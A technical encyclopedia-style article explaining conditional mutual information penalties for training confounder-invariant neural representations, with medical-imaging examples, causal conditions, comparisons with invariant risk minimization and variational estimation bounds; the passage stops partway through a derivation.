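# Conditional mutual information penalties for confounder-invariant representations

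## Confounders, learned representations and the conditional penalty

A conditional mutual information penalty is an extra term in the training objective of a predictive model, usually a neural network. It grows with the amount of information that the network's internal features carry about an unwanted variable, such as a patient's age or the make of a scanner, beyond what can be inferred from the outcome being predicted. Researchers add it because networks often rely on anything that happened to correlate with the outcome in the training data, and their predictions can fail where that correlation changes. The penalty is one of several methods for learning invariant representations, meaning features whose distribution does not change with the unwanted variable. It is distinctive because it encourages invariance among cases with the same outcome rather than across all cases.

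### A disease classifier that picks up age

In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) trained a standard image network to distinguish brain MRI scans of 122 people with HIV from scans of 223 people without it. The patients were 51 years old on average and the controls 45. Because brains change visibly with age, a network can gain some accuracy on such data by labelling older-looking brains as infected.

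The results fit that explanation well. The network's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on patients and on controls) was 71.6% over everyone and 68.4% on a subset where patients and controls had similar ages. Within that subset, it detected 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small second network to predict the controls' ages from the first network's features, and the predictions correlated with true age at 0.95. The image regions that weighed most in the diagnosis lay near the ventricles and the cerebellum, both known markers of brain ageing. The network also used information other than age, since its accuracy on the age-matched subset was clearly above the roughly 50% expected from guessing by age alone.

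Head movement in the scanner is another confounder in brain imaging. It varies with age and leaves traces in the image, so a supposed marker of brain ageing might measure little more than head movement, as *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* points out.

The HIV network has two parts. An encoder, also called a feature extractor, turns the input X, here a scan, into a vector of numbers Z, the representation. A predictor then computes the prediction Ŷ from Z alone. Training adjusts the parameters of both parts together so that Ŷ comes close to the true outcome Y, here HIV status. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how bad a single prediction is.

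An average loss does not distinguish features of a disease from features of the patients who happened to have it. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that estimate age from molecular data, in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), adds some reasons why models so often learn the wrong feature. Labels specify the answer but not how to reach it. The wrong feature may also be easier to learn or less noisy than the right one. And a very large network can memorise the few training examples where the wrong feature fails, which removes the pressure to learn a better one.

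### What counts as a confounder

In the HIV example, age is the confounder, C. Statisticians would want to know more before calling it that, because they usually use the word to mean a common cause. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of smoking, which leads people to carry cigarette lighters and also raises their risk of stroke. Carrying a lighter is therefore associated with stroke but doesn't cause it.

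Even statisticians disagree about the exact definition of a confounder. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) describes the traditional definition as any variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. But adjusting for some variables that fit this definition introduces bias. VanderWeele and Shpitser instead propose that a confounder is a member of some minimal adjustment set, which is a set of variables that removes confounding when an analyst adjusts for all of them, but not when any are left out.

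Machine-learning papers use "confounder" much more loosely. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, treat shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders as the same thing, and *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) deliberately broadens "confounder" to cover any variable that creates a misleading association. The loose and causal usages can refer to different variables in the same problem. In one common test task, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. A machine-learning paper may well call the background the confounder. On the causal reading in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the confounder is the bird's own anatomy and abilities, since these determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. That survey recommends keeping "confounder" for the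 causal sense and using "shortcut" otherwise, but few have followed this advice.

The penalty requires only the loose sense of confounder, which is a recorded variable that is associated with the outcome in the training data but should not drive the prediction. Depending on the field, papers also call it a bias variable, a sensitive attribute, a nuisance or a distractor. The definition closest to how the methods work comes from neuroimaging. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target differs between the training sample and the population where the model will be used. This definition does not depend on why the HIV patients were older, since an age gap that came purely from recruitment would distort the network's predictions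 just as badly as one with a biological cause.

A spurious correlation is an association between C and Y that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. It can reflect a fact about the world, as with waterbirds and water, or how the data were collected, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others. The second kind is common in medical imaging. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, lists chest drains that are a proxy for a collapsed lung (the drain is the treatment, so it appears after the diagnosis) and a hip-fracture dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted the label perfectly.

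### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

To penalise what Z reveals about C, one needs a number for it. Information theory builds that number from entropy, the uncertainty in a single variable:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(C|Z) is the uncertainty about C that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Z. Mutual information is the difference:

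I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z)

The same quantity has a second form, and most of the estimation methods start from that one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q coincide. If Z and C were independent, their joint distribution would equal the product of their separate distributions. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution and that product:

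I(Z;C) = D( P(Z,C) ‖ P(Z)·P(C) )

I(Z;C) is zero exactly when Z and C are independent, so it is positive for any form of dependence, including curved relationships that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses.

Conditional mutual information, or CMI, repeats the calculation separately within each value of Y and averages the results:

I(Z;C|Y) = Σ p(y) · D( P(Z,C|y) ‖ P(Z|y)·P(C|y) ) = H(C|Y) − H(C|Z,Y)

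The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when Z and C are independent within every value of Y. For the HIV network, the features would then carry no information about age within the patient group or within the control group. They could still carry some information about age across the two groups combined, because features typical of HIV would suggest a somewhat older person.

CMI can be larger than mutual information. Let Y and C be independent fair coin flips, and let Z record whether they match. Z alone gives no information about C, so I(Z;C) = 0. But Y and Z together determine C, so I(Z;C|Y) = 1 bit.

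The link between the two kinds of information is the chain rule:

I(Z,Y;C) = I(Y;C) + I(Z;C|Y)

The joint information I(Z,Y;C) is the sum of I(Y;C), the information Y alone carries about C, and the CMI, I(Z;C|Y), the information Z adds once Y is known. The dataset fixes I(Y;C) regardless of the encoder, so an encoder that minimises I(Z,Y;C) also minimises the CMI.

### The objective

With these pieces the training objective is short. Choose the encoder and the predictor to minimise

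average prediction loss + β · I(Z;C|Y)

where β is a positive number, set by the researcher, that fixes how much the penalty counts against the loss. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, use this form for image classifiers. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, reach the same place from a constraint. They ask for the representation with the most information about Y among those with I(Z;C|Y) = 0, and then relax this into maximising I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;C|Y). The two versions agree closely, because minimising the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, maximises a lower bound on I(Z;Y). Both groups also use the chain rule in practice: they replace the conditional term with the joint information I(Z,Y;C), which is easier to handle and differs from it only by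 a constant.

The penalty changes only the encoder, because once the encoder is fixed, changing the predictor cannot alter what Z contains.

Seo and colleagues give a causal argument for conditioning on Y instead of using the simpler penalty I(Z;C). The strength of that argument depends on how the data were generated. There is also an arithmetic reason to condition on Y, which can be illustrated with two coins.

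### Two coins

Let Y be a fair coin, and let C be a second coin that agrees with Y 90% of the time. Someone who sees Y still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about C, the entropy of a 90:10 coin, so I(Y;C) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

If the encoder extracts the outcome perfectly, so that Z = Y, then I(Z;C) = 0.531 bits, but I(Z;C|Y) = 0 because Z adds no information about C once Y is known. If the encoder extracts the confounder instead, so that Z = C, then I(Z;C) = 1 bit and I(Z;C|Y) = 0.469 bits.

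The unconditional penalty β·I(Z;C) thus penalizes a perfect predictor, unlike the conditional penalty. Both rank Z = Y ahead of Z = C by the same margin of 0.469 bits, but the unconditional penalty still applies when Z carries no information about C beyond what Y provides. A constant Z, which ignores the input, incurs no penalty and a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit. The perfect predictor has no loss and an unconditional penalty of 0.531β, so the constant scores better once β exceeds about 1.88. A better encoder cannot avoid this, because any representation that determines Y must carry at least I(Y;C) bits about C.

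*MIMM-X* (2025), a current method for medical images, splits the features into one block for the outcome and one for each spurious factor, then minimises the mutual information between the outcome block and the others. If the outcome block determines Y and another block determines C, their mutual information is at least I(Y;C). On data like the coins, training cannot reduce this mutual information to zero without making one of the blocks less informative about its variable.

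If the agreement between the coins falls from 90% to 10% when the model goes into use, a classifier with Z = Y still has 100% accuracy, but the accuracy of one with Z = C falls from 90% to 10%.

Ordinary training can settle on C when the input shows Y imperfectly, as scans and photographs usually do. Suppose the input contains a blurred cue to Y that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to C. C is then the more accurate predictor, and a classifier with access to both should follow C whenever they conflict, because the odds that C is right are nine to one and the odds for the cue are four to one. Its decisions would be exactly those of a classifier that had never seen the cue. The conditional penalty on the cue is zero, and a classifier that uses only the cue scores 80% before and after the shift, although on data that resemble the training data this is ten points lower than following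 C.

| Representation | Information about C (bits) | Information about C given Y (bits) | Accuracy, coins agree 90% | Accuracy, coins agree 10% | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = Y | 0.531 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Z = C | 1 | 0.469 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Blurred cue to Y | 0.173 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last column gives worst-group accuracy, which most of the image experiments report. It is the lowest accuracy in any group when the examples are grouped by their combination of outcome and confounder. The coins give four groups. The classifier with Z = C gets everything right in the two groups where the coins agree and everything wrong in the two where they differ, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% while its average is 90%. Unlike average accuracy, worst-group accuracy does not depend on how common each group is, so it can reveal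 a failure before the mix of groups changes, provided that the test data contain enough of the rare combinations to measure.

Real classifiers fail in the same way, though less completely. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* reports on classifiers that detect arterial disease from photoacoustic images, which scanners build from the sound that tissue gives off under pulsed light. Each device leaves a recognisable trace in its images. The researchers varied the association between device and disease, measured by a coefficient that is 0 for no association and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. A classifier trained on data with a coefficient of −0.5 did well only when the test data had the same association or a stronger one in the same direction, and its performance dropped sharply otherwise. The performance of a classifier trained on data with no association stayed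 steady across all the test data.

### Separation

Fairness researchers had arrived at the same condition while studying decisions such as loans, where C is a protected attribute like race. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed that a prediction Ŷ should be independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome. They called this criterion equalized odds, and it is also known as separation. For a yes-or-no outcome, it requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate at every value of C. The HIV network violates it because, among people who had the infection, it detected 65.7% of the older ones and 36.3% of the younger ones.

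Hardt and colleagues defend separation against demographic parity, an older criterion that requires Ŷ to be unconditionally independent of C. Demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y whenever outcome and attribute are correlated, while separation always allows it. The two penalties differ in the same way, but they apply to representations rather than predictions.

Separation holds exactly when the CMI, I(Ŷ;C|Y), is zero. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves this directly from the definition of CMI, and also gives a bound for the more usual case in which training leaves some CMI. The bound applies to any function of the prediction and any function of the confounder that both stay between −1 and 1 and average zero within every value of Y. The absolute covariance between them within a value of Y, averaged over Y, is at most √(2·I(Ŷ;C|Y)), with information in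 nats. A small CMI therefore limits what any such test could detect, but the limit is loose, since a CMI of 0.02 nats still permits an average absolute covariance of 0.2.

Penalizing the representation is stricter than separation requires. Since Ŷ depends on the input only through Z, I(Ŷ;C|Y) is at most I(Z;C|Y). If I(Z;C|Y) is zero, every predictor built on Z satisfies separation. A predictor can also satisfy separation by not using a part of Z that fully encodes C, but a new predictor on the same Z could use that part and violate separation.

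### Where the cases differ

The published cases share this objective, or something close to it, but differ in their data and in how they estimate the penalty. They need estimates because Z is usually a long vector of continuous values with an unknown distribution, so CMI cannot be calculated directly from its formula. Seo and colleagues use photographs of faces and birds, and train an auxiliary network whose output gives a lower bound on the information. Galstyan and colleagues use artificially coloured handwritten digits and replace information with a kernel measure of dependence, which needs no auxiliary network. Zhao and colleagues use brain scans and X-rays of children's hands, and train an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the confounder from the features while the encoder learns to prevent it. In the HIV study, they conditioned on Y by training this adversary only on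 the controls. Xu uses criminal-justice, census and bank-marketing records and face images, and penalises the model's output rather than its hidden features. The outcome and attribute each take only a few values in these data, so Xu can estimate the CMI directly from sample frequencies, without an auxiliary model.

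## When conditioning on the outcome is the right requirement

### Predicting a cause from its effect

Whether features should be independent of the confounder within each outcome, or independent of it altogether, depends on how the data were generated. The conditional requirement fits best when the outcome helps to produce the input. For example, pneumonia changes how a chest X-ray looks, so a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from the image predicts a cause from its effect, which is called anti-causal prediction. Most diagnosis from scans has this form, and so does reading handwritten digits, since the writer has a digit in mind before drawing it. Other tasks run in the causal direction, predicting an effect from its causes. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, give the example of predicting cardiovascular disease from environmental risk factors.

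In an anti-causal problem, the confounder affects the input directly, as a patient's sex affects a chest X-ray. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) describes three causal graphs in which the confounder would also be associated with the outcome. The first involves a common cause. For example, age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and also changes the brain directly, so a scan shows traces of both age and the disease. In other datasets, a third factor, such as the hospital that supplied the images, influences both the confounder and the outcome. The second graph involves selection. If some people come to hospital because of a disease and others because of an unrelated risk factor, the two will be associated among hospital patients even though neither affects the other. In the third, the confounder is a mediator, meaning that the outcome causes it, as when a collapsed lung is treated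 with a chest drain.

### Why the error rate stays the same

Galstyan and colleagues derived their constraint, I(Z;C|Y) = 0, from explicit assumptions about what changes between training and use. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities where the classifier goes into use. Galstyan and colleagues assume that:

- p(x|c,y) = q(x|c,y), so cases with the same outcome and confounder look alike in both places;
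- p(y) = q(y), so the outcome is equally common in both;
- p(c|y) ≠ q(c|y), so the mix of confounder values within an outcome differs.

A pneumonia classifier would meet these conditions if it moved from a hospital where most pneumonia patients are women to an otherwise identical one where most are men.

The encoder computes Z from X alone. If p(x|c,y) stays the same, then p(z|y,c) does too, and the features of cases with outcome y have this distribution in the new hospital:

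q(z|y) = Σ_c p(z|y,c) q(c|y)

When I(Z;C|Y) = 0, p(z|y,c) equals p(z|y) for every c. It no longer depends on c and can move outside the sum:

q(z|y) = p(z|y) Σ_c q(c|y) = p(z|y)

The features of pneumonia patients therefore have the same distribution in both hospitals, and so do the features of healthy people. Within each group, any classifier built on Z has the same error rate in both hospitals. Since pneumonia is equally common in the two hospitals, the overall error rate is also the same in both.

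Makar and D'Amour prove the corresponding result for predictions. The average loss in the new setting is a weighted average of the losses in each combination of outcome and confounder, and only the weights q(c|y) have changed. Separation makes the loss equal across confounder values within an outcome, so changing these weights doesn't change the average. They also show that the best predictor with this kind of stable loss satisfies separation if the encoder can recover the part of the input that carries the outcome's influence. That predictor still does worse on data like the training set than one that uses the confounder.

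When C and Y are associated, the unconditional requirement rules out both a perfect predictor and this best stable predictor, because their average predictions at each value of C depend on how common each outcome is there. In the coin example, a classifier that follows the blurred cue predicts heads 74% of the time when C is heads and 26% of the time when C is tails, although it never uses C.

### Which condition fits which graph

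Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a stricter requirement, counterfactual invariance. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output for each case would have been the same had C been different. For instance, changing the gender of a sentence's subject should not change a sentiment classifier's score. In most data, we can't observe both versions of a case, so they derived the independence conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy.

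| How the data arise | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Y and C both shape X | Pneumonia from X-rays | I(Z;C\|Y) = 0 |
| X influences Y; C and Y have a common cause, and there is no selection | Whether readers find a review helpful | I(Z;C) = 0 |
| X influences Y; selection ties C to Y, there is no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | The same, in an archive that favours helpful reviews by cheerful writers | I(Z;C\|Y) = 0 |

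"Purely spurious" means that the parts of the input that C affects add no information about Y once C and the other parts are known.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) uses the helpful-review example to show how conditioning on Y can backfire. Suppose book lovers are more cheerful than electronics buyers, so they write more upbeat reviews (C) and are quicker to call a review helpful (Y). Writing quality is unrelated to how upbeat a review is. Among reviews rated helpful, however, the badly written ones come disproportionately from the more generous book lovers, and so tend to be upbeat. Writing quality therefore carries information about C given Y, and the conditional penalty would discourage the classifier from using it, even though it is the feature the classifier should use, while the unconditional penalty would not.

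Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing a mismatched condition can even increase a model's dependence on the spurious factors. They cite a comparison by Tachet des Combes and colleagues in which methods that enforce the conditional version consistently beat methods that enforce the unconditional one. Wang and Veitch attribute this result to the benchmark's anti-causal tasks, an explanation that agrees with the theory but was proposed after the results were known.

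It is not always obvious which row of the table a dataset belongs in. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, consider photographs that annotators label by looking at them. The label then depends on the image, even if the task looks the same as recognising a bird whose species was known before anyone photographed it. The distinction matters less when the image shows the outcome clearly, because a representation that matches Y exactly satisfies I(Z;C|Y) = 0 however the labels arose.

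A representation can satisfy the right condition without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose every X-ray carries a mark that points up or down at random with equal probability, and one feature equals 1 if the mark points up and the patient is female, or if it points down and the patient is male, and 0 otherwise. This feature is independent of sex, but changing any patient's sex would flip it. The penalty therefore protects error rates over a population but does not guarantee anything about individual predictions.

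### The Standard Anti-Causal Model

Kavak and colleagues combine common causes, selection and mediators in one graph, which they call the Standard Anti-Causal Model, and argue that the same condition deals with all of them. Let C stand for all the recorded confounders together. Their analysis starts from the difference that the outcome makes to the prediction:

P(ŷ|y₁) − P(ŷ|y₀)

For a diagnosis, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate measures how much the prediction varies with the outcome. Kavak and colleagues split this difference into a stable effect, which runs from the outcome through the input to the prediction, an indirect effect through unwanted mediators, and a spurious effect due to common causes and selection. A predictor is causally stable if its indirect and spurious effects are both zero.

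Their Theorem 2.3 states that a predictor is causally stable if its predictions are independent of C given Y. To see why for the spurious effect, imagine that the healthy people in a study had developed Alzheimer's but kept their own ages. The classifier might still treat them differently from the actual patients, because the two groups differ in age. When C is a common cause such as age, the gap is:

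Σ_c P(ŷ|y₁,c) · [p(c|y₀) − p(c|y₁)]

Under conditional independence, P(ŷ|y₁,c) is the same for every c, so it factors out of the sum. The bracketed differences then add up to zero because each distribution sums to one. The indirect effect also vanishes, through the same cancellation that kept the error rate constant in Galstyan and colleagues' setting.

A useless predictor that gives everyone the same answer also satisfies the condition. Theorem 2.4 addresses this by adding maximum likelihood, which means choosing the predictor that gives the training labels the highest probability. When the indirect and spurious effects are zero, the stable effect is the whole difference between P(ŷ|y₁) and P(ŷ|y₀), and Kavak and colleagues take maximum likelihood to maximise that difference. This step is slightly imprecise, because likelihood also depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. But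 maximum likelihood does rule out the constant predictor whenever a better one is available. A feature that is informative about Y and independent of C given Y lowers the prediction loss and incurs no penalty, so using it gives a lower total loss than a constant at any value of β.

### Where the assumptions give way

All these results depend on overlap, the condition that every confounder value occurs, however rarely, with every outcome value. If every waterbird in the training set appears against water and every landbird against land, a background detector and a bird detector give identical outputs on every training image. Both have a CMI of zero, and the objective cannot distinguish them.

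Sparse overlap is also a problem, because the penalty for relying entirely on the confounder shrinks as the confounder becomes a better predictor of the outcome. In the coin example, an encoder that extracts only C has a CMI of 0.469 bits when the coins agree 90% of the time, 0.081 bits at 99% and 0.011 bits at 99.9%.

Galstyan and colleagues' examples lack overlap. In their coloured digits, each training colour occurs with only one digit. In their other example, a classifier detects heart disease from heartbeats and C is the patient's identity, so all of a patient's heartbeats have the same label. A network could look up the digit from the colour and still have a CMI of zero. Their classifier's success on recoloured digits must therefore be partly due to whatever makes shapes easier for the network to learn than such a lookup.

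Makar and D'Amour encountered sparse overlap when they used real chest X-rays. They selected training data in which 30% of people had pneumonia, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy people were men. An ordinary network did best on test data with the same pattern, and its performance fell quickly as the pattern weakened or reversed. A conditional penalty should have prevented this, but they trained on 64 images at a time, and on average only about two of those were of men with pneumonia, so estimates of the dependence within each outcome were unstable.

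They had more success weighting each case by p(y)p(c)/p(y,c), which makes outcome and confounder independent in the weighted data, and then applying an unconditional penalty. With their proportions, each man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6 and each woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38. The weights grow without limit as the probability of the rare combinations approaches zero, so this method also needs overlap.

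Unrecorded confounders break the guarantee for a different reason. Suppose the make of the scanner affects the image and is associated with the disease, but is not recorded. If hospitals change scanners, images of people with the same disease status and age will look different, which violates the assumption that p(x|c,y) stays fixed. A penalty on age also does not discourage the network from using the scanner's traces if scanner and age are unrelated among people with the same disease status. Kavak and colleagues argue that conditioning on the recorded confounders is still the best available approximation, as long as the input contains no usable proxy for the unrecorded ones.

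Whether to include a mediator in C depends on the task, because many mediators carry real signal. Kavak and colleagues recommend leaving useful, stable mediators out of C so that the network can use them. A chest drain is a poor guide to a collapsed lung because its presence depends on when a hospital treats its patients, but a physical effect of the disease that appears at the same rate everywhere is a good one. The graph is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how p(c|y) might change.

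The outcome and the confounder may also interact. Makar and D'Amour think it plausible that pneumonia and sex affect an X-ray more or less separately, but the same heart condition looks very different in a child's electrocardiogram and in an adult's. If the condition shows more clearly in adults, features with the same distribution at every age must leave out some of the information in adults' electrocardiograms. Puli and colleagues object on similar grounds that conditional independence is too strict, because the most informative representation may have to depend on the confounder. Kavak and colleagues reply that they constrain only the final prediction, so the network's inner layers can use age to interpret the electrocardiogram. A diagnosis that is more accurate for adults than for children still violates their condition.

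The assumption most likely to fail is that the outcome is equally common everywhere. When C is a cause of Y, a change in C usually changes the outcome rate too. For example, an older population has more Alzheimer's disease. The result q(z|y) = p(z|y) still holds because its derivation doesn't use p(y), but the overall error rate depends on p(y). If half the population has a disease, a test that detects 90% of cases and raises false alarms in 20% of healthy people is wrong 15% of the time, and a positive result means an 82% chance of disease. If 5% of the population has the disease, the same test is wrong 19.5% of the time, which is worse than declaring everyone healthy, and a positive result means only a 19% chance of disease.

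The damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. Wang and Veitch show that the new loss is the old one with each outcome reweighted by q(y)/p(y), so a small change in the rate does little harm, and they think that small changes are common in practice. The predictions themselves can follow the new rate through Bayes' rule:

q(y₁|z) / q(y₀|z) = [p(z|y₁) / p(z|y₀)] · [q(y₁) / q(y₀)]

The first ratio on the right stays constant because the features are invariant, so anyone who knows the new outcome rate can correct the predictions without retraining the encoder.

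### The rival condition behind invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), reverses the roles of features and outcome. It uses training data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them. Kamath and colleagues explain in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that this amounts to requiring the average outcome for given features, E[Y|Z], to be the same in every environment where those features occur. For a yes-or-no outcome, the condition is I(Y;C|Z) = 0, where C now denotes the environment.

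The reasoning behind IRM suits problems where some inputs cause the outcome, because the way causes produce an effect should be the same in every environment. It is less useful in anti-causal problems. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that if Y causes all of X, a rule to use only the causes of Y leaves no inputs to use.

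The chain rule shows when the two conditions conflict. Expanding I(Z,Y;C) in both possible orders gives:

I(Y;C) + I(Z;C|Y) = I(Z;C) + I(Y;C|Z)

If both conditional terms are zero, the features carry exactly as much information about C as the outcome does. A perfect predictor meets this requirement, and so does an imperfect one when the outcome is equally common in every environment, so that I(Y;C) = 0. When the outcome rate varies, an imperfect predictor that makes one term zero will generally leave the other nonzero.

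Wang and Veitch demonstrate the conflict using two features that, like the outcome, each take the value +1 or −1. The stable feature agrees with the outcome 75% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature agrees 80% to 95% of the time in the four training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The share of positive outcomes also varies across the training environments, at 10%, 90%, 30% and 70%.

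Suppose the outcome produces both the stable and the spurious feature. Given the outcome, the stable feature has the same distribution in every environment, so it satisfies I(Z;C|Y) = 0. But when it is positive, the chance of a positive outcome is 25% in one environment and 96% in another. No single classifier on this feature is optimal in both, so the feature fails IRM's condition. The classifier that Wang and Veitch trained with IRM relied on the spurious feature, which decided the prediction whenever the stable feature was positive. Judging by its scores, that classifier would be right on 42.5% of the test cases, when 75% was achievable. After they reweighted every environment to the same outcome rate, the classifier trained with IRM no longer used the spurious feature and reached 75%.

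The next experiment reversed one arrow, so that the stable feature causes the outcome, and kept the same rates of agreement. Ordinary IRM now found the right classifier, while the reweighted version gave every input a score of zero. The conditional penalty would fail here too, because the share of positive outcomes that have a positive stable feature varies from 25% to 96% between environments. If the outcome rate is 50% in every environment, both causal directions fit the data equally well and the stable feature satisfies both conditions.

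A spurious feature can also pass IRM's test. Galstyan and colleagues tried IRM on coloured digits and found it no better than ordinary training. In one set-up, each digit had two colours that no other digit shared, and the two environments differed only in how often each digit appeared in each of its colours. A classifier that used colour alone was therefore optimal in both environments.

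## Variational bounds on conditional mutual information

### Why direct calculation fails

Written as an average over cases, CMI has two equivalent forms:

I(Z;C|Y) = E log [p(c|z,y) / p(c|y)] = E log [p(z|c,y) / p(z|y)]

Here E is the average over the data. We can find p(c|y) by counting when the confounder and the outcome each take only a few values. The other distributions involve Z and are much harder to find. Finding p(z|y) exactly would require averaging the encoder's output over every possible input with outcome y, and finding p(c|z,y) exactly would require many cases with the same features.

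Image networks often produce several hundred continuous features, so no two cases share the same Z. If an analyst estimates CMI by counting anyway, each value of Z occurs once, with a single value of C, so Z appears to determine C. The estimated CMI is then H(C|Y), the largest value possible, whatever the encoder computes. Rounding every feature to two levels doesn't help, because 512 features would still have about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2020) points out that older estimators based on kernels or nearest neighbours become unreliable as the number of features grows. The gradients needed to train the encoder are also difficult to calculate with these estimators.

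A variational bound replaces an unknown distribution or function with a fitted one, usually a small neural network. The resulting error is often a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the researcher knows whether the estimate lies above or below the true value.

Whether a bound is upper or lower matters a great deal for a penalty. An upper bound of 0.1 bits means the CMI is at most 0.1 bits, but with a lower bound of 0.1 bits the CMI could be anywhere from there up to H(C|Y), and training can reduce the estimate without removing any information from Z. Most of the early neural estimators were lower bounds because their inventors wanted to maximise information.

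### A classifier as the adversary

The simplest bound uses a classifier that predicts the confounder from the features and the outcome. Let q(c|z,y) be the probability that this classifier assigns to c. For any classifier,

H(C|Z,Y) = −E log q(c|z,y) − E D( p(c|z,y) ‖ q(c|z,y) )

The term −E log q(c|z,y) is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, and the divergence is the part of that loss due to imperfect fitting. Since I(Z;C|Y) = H(C|Y) − H(C|Z,Y), it follows that

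I(Z;C|Y) = H(C|Y) + E log q(c|z,y) + E D( p(c|z,y) ‖ q(c|z,y) )

Dropping the divergence leaves a lower bound, H(C|Y) + E log q(c|z,y), known as the Barber-Agakov bound. It equals the uncertainty about C given Y, minus the classifier's loss. If C is continuous, such as age, q is a probability density. For a normal density with fixed variance, the loss is the squared prediction error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

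Fitting the classifier better raises the bound towards the CMI, whereas the encoder's task is to lower it. Putting the two together gives adversarial training:

min over encoder and predictor, max over q: average prediction loss + β · [H(C|Y) + E log q(c|z,y)]

H(C|Y) does not depend on the encoder, so training can leave it out. The penalty is conditional because the adversary receives Y. If the adversary receives only Z, the bound is on I(Z;C) and the penalty is unconditional. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) describes conditioning on Y either by giving it to the adversary as an extra input or by training a separate adversary for each outcome. Training an adversary on one outcome alone, as Zhao and colleagues did with the controls in their HIV study, penalises only that outcome's share of the CMI.

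The coin example shows how badly a lower bound can mislead. If the encoder extracts only the confounder, then Z = C and the CMI is 0.469 bits. An adversary that ignores Z and predicts C from Y alone has a loss of 0.469 bits, so the bound is 0. An adversary that always predicts 50:50 has a loss of 1 bit, so the bound is −0.531 bits.

Even a well-trained adversary can fail after the encoder's next update. Suppose the adversary has learned that Z = C and gives 99% probability to the coin that Z indicates. If the encoder now reverses its code, so that Z is 1 whenever C is 0, the adversary always gives the correct coin only 1% probability. Its loss rises to 6.64 bits and the bound falls to −6.17 bits, but the CMI is still 0.469 bits. Once the adversary learns the new code, the encoder can reverse it again. Real encoders change more gradually, but this problem is why researchers usually update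 the adversary several times for each encoder update.

Song and colleagues show that if the adversary's average divergence from the true p(c|z,y) is at most ℓ, adding ℓ to the classifier bound gives a guaranteed upper bound on the information. However, calculating ℓ requires the unknown distribution p(c|z,y). They trained with ten adversary updates per encoder update. When they tried one, two, five and ten with an unconditional penalty, the estimated information about the sensitive attribute stayed between 0.06 and 0.10 on census records, with no clear trend, but rose from 0.17 to 0.28 on health records. They concluded that the final representation was not very sensitive to the number of updates, although the rise on health records seems to weaken that conclusion a little.

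More updates do not help if the adversary is too simple to recover the confounder from the features. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, warn that a more powerful classifier may recover a confounder that the training adversary missed. A low adversarial penalty is therefore evidence only about the adversary's own family of classifiers, and a fair test requires training a new, stronger classifier on the finished representation.

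### Subtracting two fitted log-likelihoods

To report the classifier bound as a number, one needs H(C|Y). Counts supply it when C and Y take few values, but not when C is continuous or when Y is something like a paragraph of text. An obvious remedy is to fit another classifier that predicts C from Y alone, and to measure how much Z improves the prediction:

E [log q(c|z,y) − log q(c|y)]

This looks like the definition of CMI with fitted distributions in place of the true ones. But each classifier has its own fitting error, and the errors enter with opposite signs:

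E [log q(c|z,y) − log q(c|y)] = I(Z;C|Y) − E D( p(c|z,y) ‖ q(c|z,y) ) + E D( p(c|y) ‖ q(c|y) )

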